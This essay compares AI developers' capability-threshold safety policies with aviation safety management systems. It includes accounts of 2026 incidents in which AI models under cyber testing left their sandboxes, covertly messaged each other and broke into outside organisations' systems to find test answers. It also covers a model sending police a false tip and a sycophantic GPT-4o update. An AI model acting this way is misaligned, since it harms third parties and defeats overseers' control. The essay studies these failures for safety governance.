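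The manual gives the example of an organisation trying to reduce runway excursions, in which aircraft leave the runway. It has 100 excursions per million take-offs and landings in 2018 and wants to halve that rate by 2022. It sets targets of fewer than 78 in 2019 and fewer than 64 in 2020. It meets the 2019 target, but in 2020 it misses the target and the rate passes an alert level in two reporting periods in a row. Its managers now know, with two years left, that their measures aren't working as they had hoped.

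Managers learn almost nothing from an indicator that always shows zero, and the manual warns against choosing a measure just because it is easy to collect. Targets for the number of safety reports can also backfire, because an airline's staff may keep quiet about problems to stay under a maximum or send in trivial reports to reach a minimum. In such cases, ICAO prefers monitoring the trend to setting a target. It also recommends reviewing the indicators periodically, since an organisation's main risks and the data available to it will change.

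### How an alert level works

An alert level, which ICAO's manual also calls a trigger, is the value of an indicator at which someone should look more closely. Analysts commonly set it from the average of the indicator's past values and their standard deviation, a measure of how far those values usually are from the average. They calculate the standard deviation by squaring each value's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If the average is *μ* and the standard deviation is *σ*, the usual alert levels are *μ* + *σ*, *μ* + 2*σ* and *μ* + 3*σ*.

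ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* works through a small example. The rates for 2012 to 2015 are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5, so the average is 3.0. Each rate differs from the average by 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The alert lines for 2016 are one, two and three standard deviations above the average, at 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. The rate was exactly on the lowest line in two of the four earlier years, so a single value at that level would not be unusual.

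For this reason, the alert rules account for how long a high rate lasts. In an SMS course, ICAO (2015) taught that an alert follows if one point is above the third line, two consecutive points are above the second, or three consecutive points are above the first.

Suppose the airline with the valley route tracks unstable approaches across its whole network. Last year the monthly rate averaged 4.0 per 1,000 landings, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so this year's lines are at 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. In the first three months after the route opens, the rates are 4.6, 4.7 and 4.6. All three are above the first line, so the third month triggers an alert, even though no single rate is high enough to reach the second line.

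Three months in a row above the first line deserve attention because chance alone would rarely produce them. If the monthly rates were independent and followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the rate would be above the first line in about 16 percent of months, or nearly two months a year, even if nothing had changed. The chance that three particular months in a row would all be above it is about 0.16³ ≈ 0.004, or 1 in 250. Because such a run could start in any of several months, the chance of a false alert under this rule is about 3 percent over a year. Real rates aren't independent, because a stormy winter can raise several months together, so false alerts will be somewhat more common.

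Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Manual Advisory (AMA) No. 571.101/1* warns that a large increase in failures may go unnoticed if the alert level is too high, while ordinary variation will produce too many alerts if it is too low. Basing the lines on past performance is a reasonable compromise, but the lines then rise after a bad year. If the airline did nothing and its rate settled at around 5.0 with the same variation, next year's lines would be at 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5. A month at 5.4, which is well above this year's second line, would then trigger no alert. Greater variation in one year also raises the next year's lines. Fixed targets help because they don't rise when performance gets worse.

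Regulators differ on how much an alert means. Under ICAO's manual, passing the line isn't necessarily a sign of failure, and managers may decide whether to act based on the circumstances. Tanzania's aviation regulator (TCAA, 2025) treats the trend as acceptable while the rate of events stays below the line and unacceptable once it passes. This is easier for an inspector to apply, but it could encourage a company to stop thinking about events while the rate is below the line.

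ICAO is also cautious about where to use alert levels. They suit technical systems such as engines, which produce plenty of reliable numbers, but are arguably less relevant where people play a large part. Unstable approaches depend on pilots and controllers as well as weather and machines, so an alert about them deserves less trust than one from an engine sensor. Annex 19 doesn't require an alert level for every indicator.

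### Once round the loop

The airline's analysts now look for the cause of the alert. The network has about 20,000 landings a month, so a rate of 4.6 per 1,000 means 92 unstable approaches. Thirteen of these were at the valley airport, which had only 240 landings, a rate of about 54 per 1,000. Everywhere else the rate was still 4.0.

The pilots on the route had done their simulator training and kept to the wind limit. But shortly after the route opened, the airline's schedulers had moved several arrivals to the late afternoon, when the gusts are strongest. The airport hadn't yet moved its wind sensor, so the reported wind was often below the limit when the real wind was above it, which meant the limit was not an effective control.

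After this finding, the airline returns to risk management. Its staff redo the system analysis with the new timetable and propose moving the flights back to the morning and using wind readings from a better position. They assess whether these changes would make the risk acceptable, then put them in place and watch the rate again.

The airline could have caught the problem sooner. Its schedulers' revision of an existing system should have started an assessment, but they probably saw it as an ordinary timetable change. The network-wide indicator was also slow to pick up a local problem, and the valley airport had had around 40 unstable approaches by the time of the alert. The usual rate would have produced about one a month there, so an indicator for that airport alone would have shown the difference in the first month. A pilot's report of the afternoon gusts in the first week could have alerted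 the airline before either indicator did.

### Who must have an SMS

The 2024 extension of Part 5 covers manufacturers, charter and commuter operators, and air-tour companies. The FAA approves an aircraft's design with a type certificate and its manufacture with a production certificate. A manufacturer's duties depend on which it holds.

| Organisation | What it must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
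| Airlines that already had an SMS | Revise it to meet the new requirements | 28 May 2025 |
| Existing charter, commuter and air-tour operators | Put an SMS in place and declare that it complies | 28 May 2027 |
| Existing manufacturers that hold a production certificate and hold or license the design | Submit a plan for FAA approval | 28 November 2024 |
| The same manufacturers | Put the SMS in place | 28 May 2027 |
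| Design holders that already license another company to build the product | The same plan and SMS as the manufacturers | The same two dates |

A company that applies to become a manufacturer of this kind has 36 months from submitting its plan. The rule excludes companies that make only parts, those that hold approval only for modifications to someone else's design, and foreign companies whose designs the FAA has accepted on the basis of another country's approval. The FAA estimated that the extension would cost $47.4 million a year, not counting the cost of fixing any hazards the companies find, and didn't quantify the benefits.

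When a single pilot does everything in a business, the FAA doesn't require the pilot to appoint safety managers or run a confidential reporting system for employees. The pilot still has to look for hazards and control them.

ICAO's list is longer. Besides airlines and manufacturers, countries must require an SMS from air traffic services, certified airports and heliports, maintenance companies that serve international operators, and flying schools whose training exposes them to risks from aircraft operations. The 2025 amendment also recommends that countries periodically consider whether other parts of the industry, such as ground handling, need one.

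## Where do the two designs really differ?

The two designs differ in which events trigger an assessment and in how much the organisation decides before it knows the facts. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, while Part 5 calls for one whenever an airline revises a system. Both designs depend on tests, safeguards and managers who approve decisions.

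| Question | Capability thresholds | Safety management system |
|---|---|---|
| What starts an assessment? | A new or notably more capable model, or a set time since the last full test | A new or revised system, a new procedure, a newly found hazard or a failing control |
| What does the organisation watch in between? | Misuse, jailbreaks and the state of the safeguards, but seldom the dangerous ability itself | Daily operations, incidents, audits, confidential reports and safety indicators |
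| What must follow from a bad result? | Safeguards promised in advance, or a delay until they are ready | A fresh assessment, then whatever controls make the risk acceptable by the company's own definition |
| Who or what does it cover? | Each frontier model, for a short list of dangers | The people, procedures and equipment that affect safety, including links with other organisations |

### What starts the work

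A threshold policy covers a change only if it affects a capability on the developer's list, whereas a safety management system covers almost any change that could affect safety.

Suppose an AI developer's engineers connect an existing model to a system that orders laboratory supplies. The model's weights haven't changed, and it would get the same score on last month's biology questions. If the developer's policy requires action only for a notably more capable model, nobody has to do anything. If the developer had to follow Part 5, the connection would count as a revision of an existing system, and staff would have to look for hazards before switching it on. Real policies fall somewhere in between, as OpenAI's rule on reassessing finetuned models shows.

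Some hazards are also hard to express as abilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards something other than what they want, as a well-established hazard. A model can have the wrong goal whether or not it is highly capable. The paper finds the current approach to AI hazards inconsistent on this point, because it is unclear whether a wrong goal is a hazard in itself or only in a superintelligent model that schemes.

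A short list has advantages. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier safety policies with international risk management standards. It credits the policies with concrete mechanisms made for frontier AI, such as thresholds and evaluation triggers. The standards require a more systematic search for risks, but they are often abstract, and their publishers update them too slowly for AI. A general duty to look for hazards does little to help a tester choose biology questions.

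### Deciding before or after the result

A developer with a threshold policy promises its response before it has a dangerous model. By the time a bad test result arrives, the company has paid for the training and probably has a release date in mind, so its safety staff benefit from having an earlier promise to cite. But the company has to guess what protection a future model will need. An airline can choose a control to suit a hazard it has already found, but the managers who judge whether the risk is acceptable may also want the new route that creates it.

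The difference is smaller in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve developers it covered used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Anthropic and OpenAI had also left the safeguards for their highest thresholds largely undefined. In those cases the commitment only partly specified what would happen once a threshold was crossed, so the company would have had to use its judgement.

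Aviation also fixes some responses in advance. The wind limit at the valley airport is an if-then rule that the airline set through its SMS and can revise the same way.

Regulators set other limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites an FAA limit of less than one per billion flight hours on failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. But that figure comes from a 1988 FAA document on aircraft system design, and Part 5 contains nothing like it. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI policies, which typically have no explicit numerical risk thresholds, with risk management in aviation and nuclear power. That contrast is fair for aircraft design but much weaker for an SMS. Airlines use an SMS in addition to limits that regulators have already set, whereas most AI developers have had to write both the limits and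 the process themselves.

### What the gap between checks costs

AI developers' models become more capable between annual reviews, at least from one release to the next, while an airliner does not, so the time between checks matters more for AI. If a measured ability doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) over *D* months.

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to estimate how long each one takes them. It then fits a curve for each AI model that relates the length of a task for people to the model's chance of success. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of tasks the model can do, and the model usually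 finishes them several times faster than a person would.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months in November. At that rate it grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six months and 10 in a year. METR (2026) estimated a longer doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which gives factors of about 1.4, 1.9 and 3.6 over the same three intervals.

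Anthropic's decision in October 2024 to extend its limit between assessments from three months to six matters more at the faster pace. At the older pace, the extension raised the possible growth between assessments only from a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, and a large rise in effective compute would have triggered an earlier test anyway. At the pace of November 2026, the same extension would raise it from 1.8 to 3.2.

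A developer also needs time to install safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning line and nobody acts until the next check, *D* months later. If the safeguards then take *L* months, ability will have grown by a factor of 2^((*D*+*L*)/*T*) before they are ready, so the warning line has to be below the dangerous level by at least that factor. With six months between checks and three months for the safeguards, the factor is 2^(9/3.6) = 2^2.5, or about 5.7. If the dangerous level were a 40-hour task, the developer would have to start installing safeguards when its models could do seven-hour tasks.

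| Months between checks | Safeguards take 1 month | Safeguards take 3 months | Safeguards take 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 18 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 12 | 12 | 18 | 102 |

Putting safeguards in place a month sooner reduces the margin a developer needs by as much as testing a month sooner. Even constant monitoring would not remove the need for an early warning. A developer that tested its models every day but needed a year to secure their weights would still need a tenfold margin.

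Pausing helps more. If the developer stops training more capable models as soon as one crosses the warning line, ability stops growing while the safeguards are being built, and the margin in the main example falls from 5.7 to 3.2. The margin should be somewhat higher than 3.2, since users may find better ways to prompt the existing models. A company unwilling to pause should therefore set its warning line lower than one that is willing.

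### How far to trust the calculation

The doubling time is steadier than the individual measurements used to calculate it. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 4.2 times the central estimate, a gap equal to seven and a half months of growth at the recent pace, so measurement error alone could use up most of a nine-month margin.

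*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler, reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A 10 percent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the margin between about 4.8 and 6.9 instead of at 5.7, which is tolerable. The blogger couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time.

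Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly regularly with task length, so this problem affects older models more than current ones.

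The biggest limitation is that task length measures ability, not risk. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and its follow-up work found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. The 3.6-month doubling time may not apply to a model's usefulness to someone making a biological weapon. Even in cybersecurity, a factor of 5.7 in task length could be a wide safety margin or almost none. Longer tasks might add little danger if attackers lack something else they need, but a great deal if the model can do the last step that used to require an expert.

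Risk can also rise while a model's abilities stay the same, because safeguards can fail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that allows itself one month to respond to a new risk. In its simulation, somebody discovers a universal jailbreak, and the risk passes the acceptable level three months later. The developer therefore has about two months to notice the jailbreak and one to deal with it. Reviews scheduled around new models could easily come too late, whereas safety assurance in aviation exists mainly to check existing controls.

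### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

Campos and colleagues try to combine the two designs. Most of them worked at SaferAI, an organisation that also rates developers' safety policies. Their scheme starts with a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk that a developer will accept. Ideally a regulator would set it, as the FAA does for aircraft failures. It could be a limit of 10 percent a year on the chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. (That is their illustration, and it seems a remarkably high limit.)

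The developer then breaks each route to harm into steps and estimates how likely each step is, with the help of expert surveys. It uses this risk model to choose two kinds of indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the danger, most often a model's score on a test, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own threshold.

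*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example for cyberattacks that pairs a capability threshold with a required safeguard. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain security level 3 on RAND's scale for protecting model weights. This is meant to keep the risk of economic damage of around $500 million below 1 percent a year. Any two of capability, security and accepted risk determine the third. A developer that wants a more capable model must therefore improve its security or openly accept more risk, and one that can't reach the required security level must stop development until it can.

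So far this resembles an ordinary if-then commitment with the level of acceptable risk written down. The scheme moves closer to an SMS because the developer has to keep measuring both indicators during training and after release. One possible control indicator is the number of jailbroken conversations per month. If it rises too far, the developer has to act even if the model hasn't changed, much as an airline investigates when unstable approaches pass an alert level. Risk indicators can also track events outside the company, such as an increase in criminals' use of language models.

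Campos and colleagues also want testers to search for dangers that nobody has listed. They give the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer might have assumed that a model could help with a weapon only by using what it learned in training, but a user can now supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The developer would have to revise its assumptions about the risk, and possibly both thresholds.

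The weak point is the link between a test score and a yearly probability of harm. The paper concedes that this link is hard to establish with current methods, so a figure like 1 percent may be mostly expert guesswork. Writing the figure down is still useful because outsiders can dispute it and see whether the company later relaxes it.

The scheme also still centres on the model. It recommends an aviation-style culture in which employees can report problems without retaliation, but it has no clear counterpart to Part 5's rule that a new procedure or revised system must trigger an assessment. Testers who explore a model may not find out that a contractor has connected a test server to the wrong network.

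Developers were a long way from this scheme at the end of 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's staff scored twelve policies against criteria based on it, and the scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and none reached 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. SaferAI was applying its own standard. It also scored documents, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score. A wider group that included SaferAI reached a similar general view in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), concluding that emerging practices in frontier AI often don't fit established risk management and may even undermine it.

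### What each design should catch and miss

If these differences matter, each design's record should show them. Capability thresholds should work best when a new model gains a listed ability that testers know how to measure. The developer should notice the ability before release and add safeguards that it would otherwise have added later or not at all. Thresholds should do worse with dangers that arise from how a company runs its models, including mistakes in testing and internal use, and with safeguards that weaken after release. They should also become less useful as models become too capable for the tests to measure. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

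An SMS is probably good at finding frequent, small problems that leave traces in data or staff reports, including problems nobody predicted. It is probably poor at anticipating a rare disaster with no near misses before it. It may also miss slow changes in how people work, partly because of the tools that safety managers use. ICAO's *SRM Methods Overview and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026) compares seven risk assessment methods. Psych Safety's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies*, which summarises the guidance, reports that the most common method, a grid that ranks hazards by likelihood and severity, fails five of seven tests of whether a method can deal with complex systems. The tests cover factors such as outside pressure on an organisation and the gradual erosion of its defences.

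The two designs should therefore tend to fail in different ways. Failures under a threshold policy should mostly involve something the developer wasn't testing for. An airline with an SMS is more likely to have already had the warning, in a report or a data file, but judged the risk acceptable or acted too slowly. This account would be less plausible if serious AI incidents mainly involved abilities listed in the policies, or if most airline accidents came without warning.

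## What have capability thresholds caught and missed?

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest public case of a threshold catching something. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. OpenAI acted without waiting to confirm that Astra had reached the Critical level, much as Anthropic had acted under uncertainty with its ASL-3 protections a year earlier.

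The finding came on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that requires a model to write working attacks for known software flaws. That score was hard to interpret because the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

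At the Critical level, OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against Astra itself taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised, both during development and after release. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve, that Astra still complied with.

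OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that the company set up to guard against unauthorised actions during development. The monitors check the model's reasoning and tool use. A serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This safeguard is substantial and adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computation it covers.

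OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had deployed broadly.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, it paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls. On 18 August, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still paused and the largest planned training run was on hold, but smaller runs continued. The largest run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical.

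Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow down development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. Slowing down is milder than halting, but OpenAI can defend it under the framework's wording. The halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and in early August OpenAI only suspected that Astra had. For a model that is forecast to reach that level, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, which OpenAI was adding. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had specified its safeguards, so the condition for a halt had arguably lapsed.

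This defence depends on the gap in the wording described earlier, which lets a halt end before it begins. Outsiders also can't check it, because the announcements of August and early September list many controls but not the Critical standard that the controls had to meet. OpenAI also hadn't made the framework update that it had expected to finish before it had a Critical model.

It is also hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI had already stopped some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks over a July incident unrelated to Astra. The threshold clearly led to tighter controls on internal work with Astra and more testing before its release, but not to the complete stop that most readers of the framework would have expected.

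### Tests that caused harm

In the July incident, OpenAI's safety testing damaged another company. OpenAI was measuring the cyber ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable research model that it never meant to release. It used ExploitGym, a test in which models must develop working attacks on software. The test was supposed to run in isolation from the internet, but the models got into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July.

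OpenAI's later technical report shows that there were warnings for nearly two months. In late May an internal team saw AI agents exchanging messages in unintended ways and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July a second alert led investigators to a serious compromise of an internal service. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet appreciate the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

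The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and linked the two cases the next day.

The safeguards that might have prevented this applied to released products. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work, because they would have hidden what the models could do. This was in line with its framework, which tells testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. At the High level, the framework required protection against a model's own misbehaviour only in a "large-scale internal deployment". It required safeguards throughout development only at the Critical level. A test of a research prototype didn't clearly fall under either rule.

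OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of internal coding agents, and this monitoring didn't cover every research run. The security tool had flagged the activity on 27 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* says that the model was never being monitored, which is too strong if it means that nobody was watching at all. OpenAI lacked a rule on which kinds of model behaviour staff must report, to whom, and who could then order a stop. It has since started writing one.

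This case only partly fits the idea that threshold policies mostly fail on things developers aren't testing for. OpenAI had cyber ability on its list and was testing for it at the time. Its framework had also warned in April 2025 that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. But the framework dealt mainly with what a model could do after release or in wide internal use, and the harm came from the test. The weeks beforehand look more like the failure expected of an airline with an SMS, in which somebody has already seen the warning and judged it tolerable.

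### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In the worst, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the break-in.

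Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. As at OpenAI, the safeguards used in released models were off. Anthropic names several checks that could have helped, including confirming beforehand that the machines were isolated, watching the logs during the test, and reading the transcripts more carefully afterwards.

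In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic came across a fourth incident that the search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

A milder case came out in October. Anthropic had been asking Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was doing this on 18 July when it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation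 that it had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms. The tip ended up as spam and no detective followed it up. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police department criticised how long this took.

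| What happened | When | Who noticed first | How long the developer took to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models entered Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 8 days |
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered real systems | January | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |
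| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to police | 18 July | Anthropic, in its logs | 72 days |

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found similar cases in its own work. The institute hadn't told the models to avoid the internet, and in the case involving Claude Mythos 5 it had deliberately given the model access. Testing practice in general hadn't kept up with what the models could do. Carelessness at any one company doesn't explain much, since several organisations made related mistakes within a few months.

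None of these events came close to the harms that frontier safety policies are meant to prevent. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. On that definition, the thresholds didn't fail at their stated purpose. But an airline would treat events like these as valuable evidence about its controls, and Anthropic had some of that evidence in its files for months without knowing it. A capability threshold would not have helped in the Philadelphia case, because filling in a web form is not a dangerous capability.

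### What a review of the test set-up might have asked

Part 5 doesn't apply to AI developers, so any account of what it would have changed is inference. On a natural reading, a new test environment would be a new system, and putting a much more capable model into an old environment would be a revision of an existing one. Either would require a system analysis before the first run.

That analysis has to cover interfaces, such as the one between Anthropic and Irregular. Both companies believed the machines were offline, and a reviewer would have had to ask which of them was going to check. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify that machines are offline before every evaluation.

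The analysis must also cover the system's purpose and the conditions it works in. OpenAI found after the incident that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any of its models. These tasks were a large part of why the models started looking for other ways to succeed. ExploitGym's developers had already said that some tasks might be impossible, so a reviewer would have had grounds to ask what a very persistent model would do with an impossible task. In the Philadelphia case, the equivalent question is who receives whatever the model types into a stranger's website.

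An airline that removes a risk control, even for a good reason, has to consider whether the risk is still acceptable without it. Both developers removed the controls on their models and trusted the test environment to contain them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts that the company had largely relied on that one layer of defence when it needed several. Anthropic also changed the wording of its instructions. The statement "You have no internet access" was false in these tests, so testers should now tell a model not to use the internet, which remains a clear instruction even if somebody has set up the machine wrongly.

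The argument for an SMS is stronger for the weeks after the tests began, because it requires less foresight. Under Part 5, an organisation that discovers an ineffective control has to go back to system analysis. OpenAI discovered one on 5 July. It repaired the specific weaknesses and resumed testing two days later, and the intrusion began within the week. In a fresh analysis, OpenAI would have had to consider whether it could still trust the environment for models this capable, and the people deciding whether to resume would probably have learned of the May and June observations. That might have delayed the restart, though OpenAI could also have approved it after a hurried analysis.

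### A careful company can still miss the fault

Anthropic's experience is good evidence against this argument. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. The teams reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing traffic by default and tightened controls on the environments where models run. Most teams had finished by early summer. Anthropic concedes that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by other companies.

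That could happen because people looking for the most exposed parts of a business will overlook a test range full of invented companies, which holds nothing worth stealing. The same staff would probably have completed a Part 5 assessment with the same assumptions.

Human judgement failed in another review that spring. Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, so it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than a tenth of them. It later found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake on 27 June.

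So a formal process would not have guaranteed a better result. But in the April effort, Anthropic's security team chose where to look, whereas under a rule like Part 5, introducing a new system is itself a reason to examine it. Someone would have had to write down why a test range was safe, which is useful if colleagues read the explanation and can challenge it.

### GPT-4o and the sycophancy update

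Some harms fall outside the listed categories. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is dated 15 April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The company explained what had gone wrong in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Among other changes, it had started to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed this new training signal had weakened the one that had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well in standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour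 felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the measurements were favourable.

No capability threshold was involved. Under OpenAI's criteria, none should have been, because the harm was below the scale the framework covers and the company could undo the change within days by restoring the old model. A developer that set thresholds for every way a chatbot can harm people would have a very long list and might not test for anything on it properly.

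The episode is better evidence for the other half of an SMS. The expert testers had in effect filed hazard reports, but OpenAI had no rule requiring it to investigate them before release. The user trial measured whether people liked the answers, when the problem was that the model had learned to say what people liked. ICAO's guidance on indicators would lead a manager to look for this flaw. Observation after release worked much better, since OpenAI realised its mistake over a weekend. Learning this way was acceptable because the damage was mostly reversible, which would not be true of damage from a biological weapon.

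### Thresholds with unclear wording

Even for a danger on the list, a threshold works only if testers can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". The expert assessments OpenAI described in September involved one browser and one operating system. Browsers and operating systems are widely used, so it was reasonable and cautious to count this as enough. Another company could have concluded from the same results that two systems were too few.

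A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The July incident seems to closely match that definition. OpenAI's technical report says the incident demonstrated that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Yet OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High, and in September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical.

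The difference may be because the agents in July worked as a group, shared what they found, and used passwords and keys that people had carelessly left in public, which makes a target less hardened than it looks. OpenAI also shut down the research model and locked away its weights, a harsher response than Astra received, so the rating may have made little practical difference in that case. The case still shows that a company can see behaviour close to what its threshold describes without declaring the threshold crossed.

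### Results that depend on the set-up

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out its full ability by letting it reason for longer, giving it better tools or removing its tendency to refuse.

ExploitGym shows how large these effects can be. To find the upper limit of some agents' abilities, OpenAI gave them far more room to reason than its products allow. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to go outside the bounds of its task. After the incident, OpenAI found that giving a model ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce how often it tried to compromise the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. A test under ordinary product conditions might easily have missed the behaviour. Conditions that reveal more about a model also make the test more dangerous to run, so developers need to strengthen containment as they improve elicitation.

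A benchmark also cannot measure capability beyond its maximum score. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, so the test could not distinguish it from a model twice as capable.
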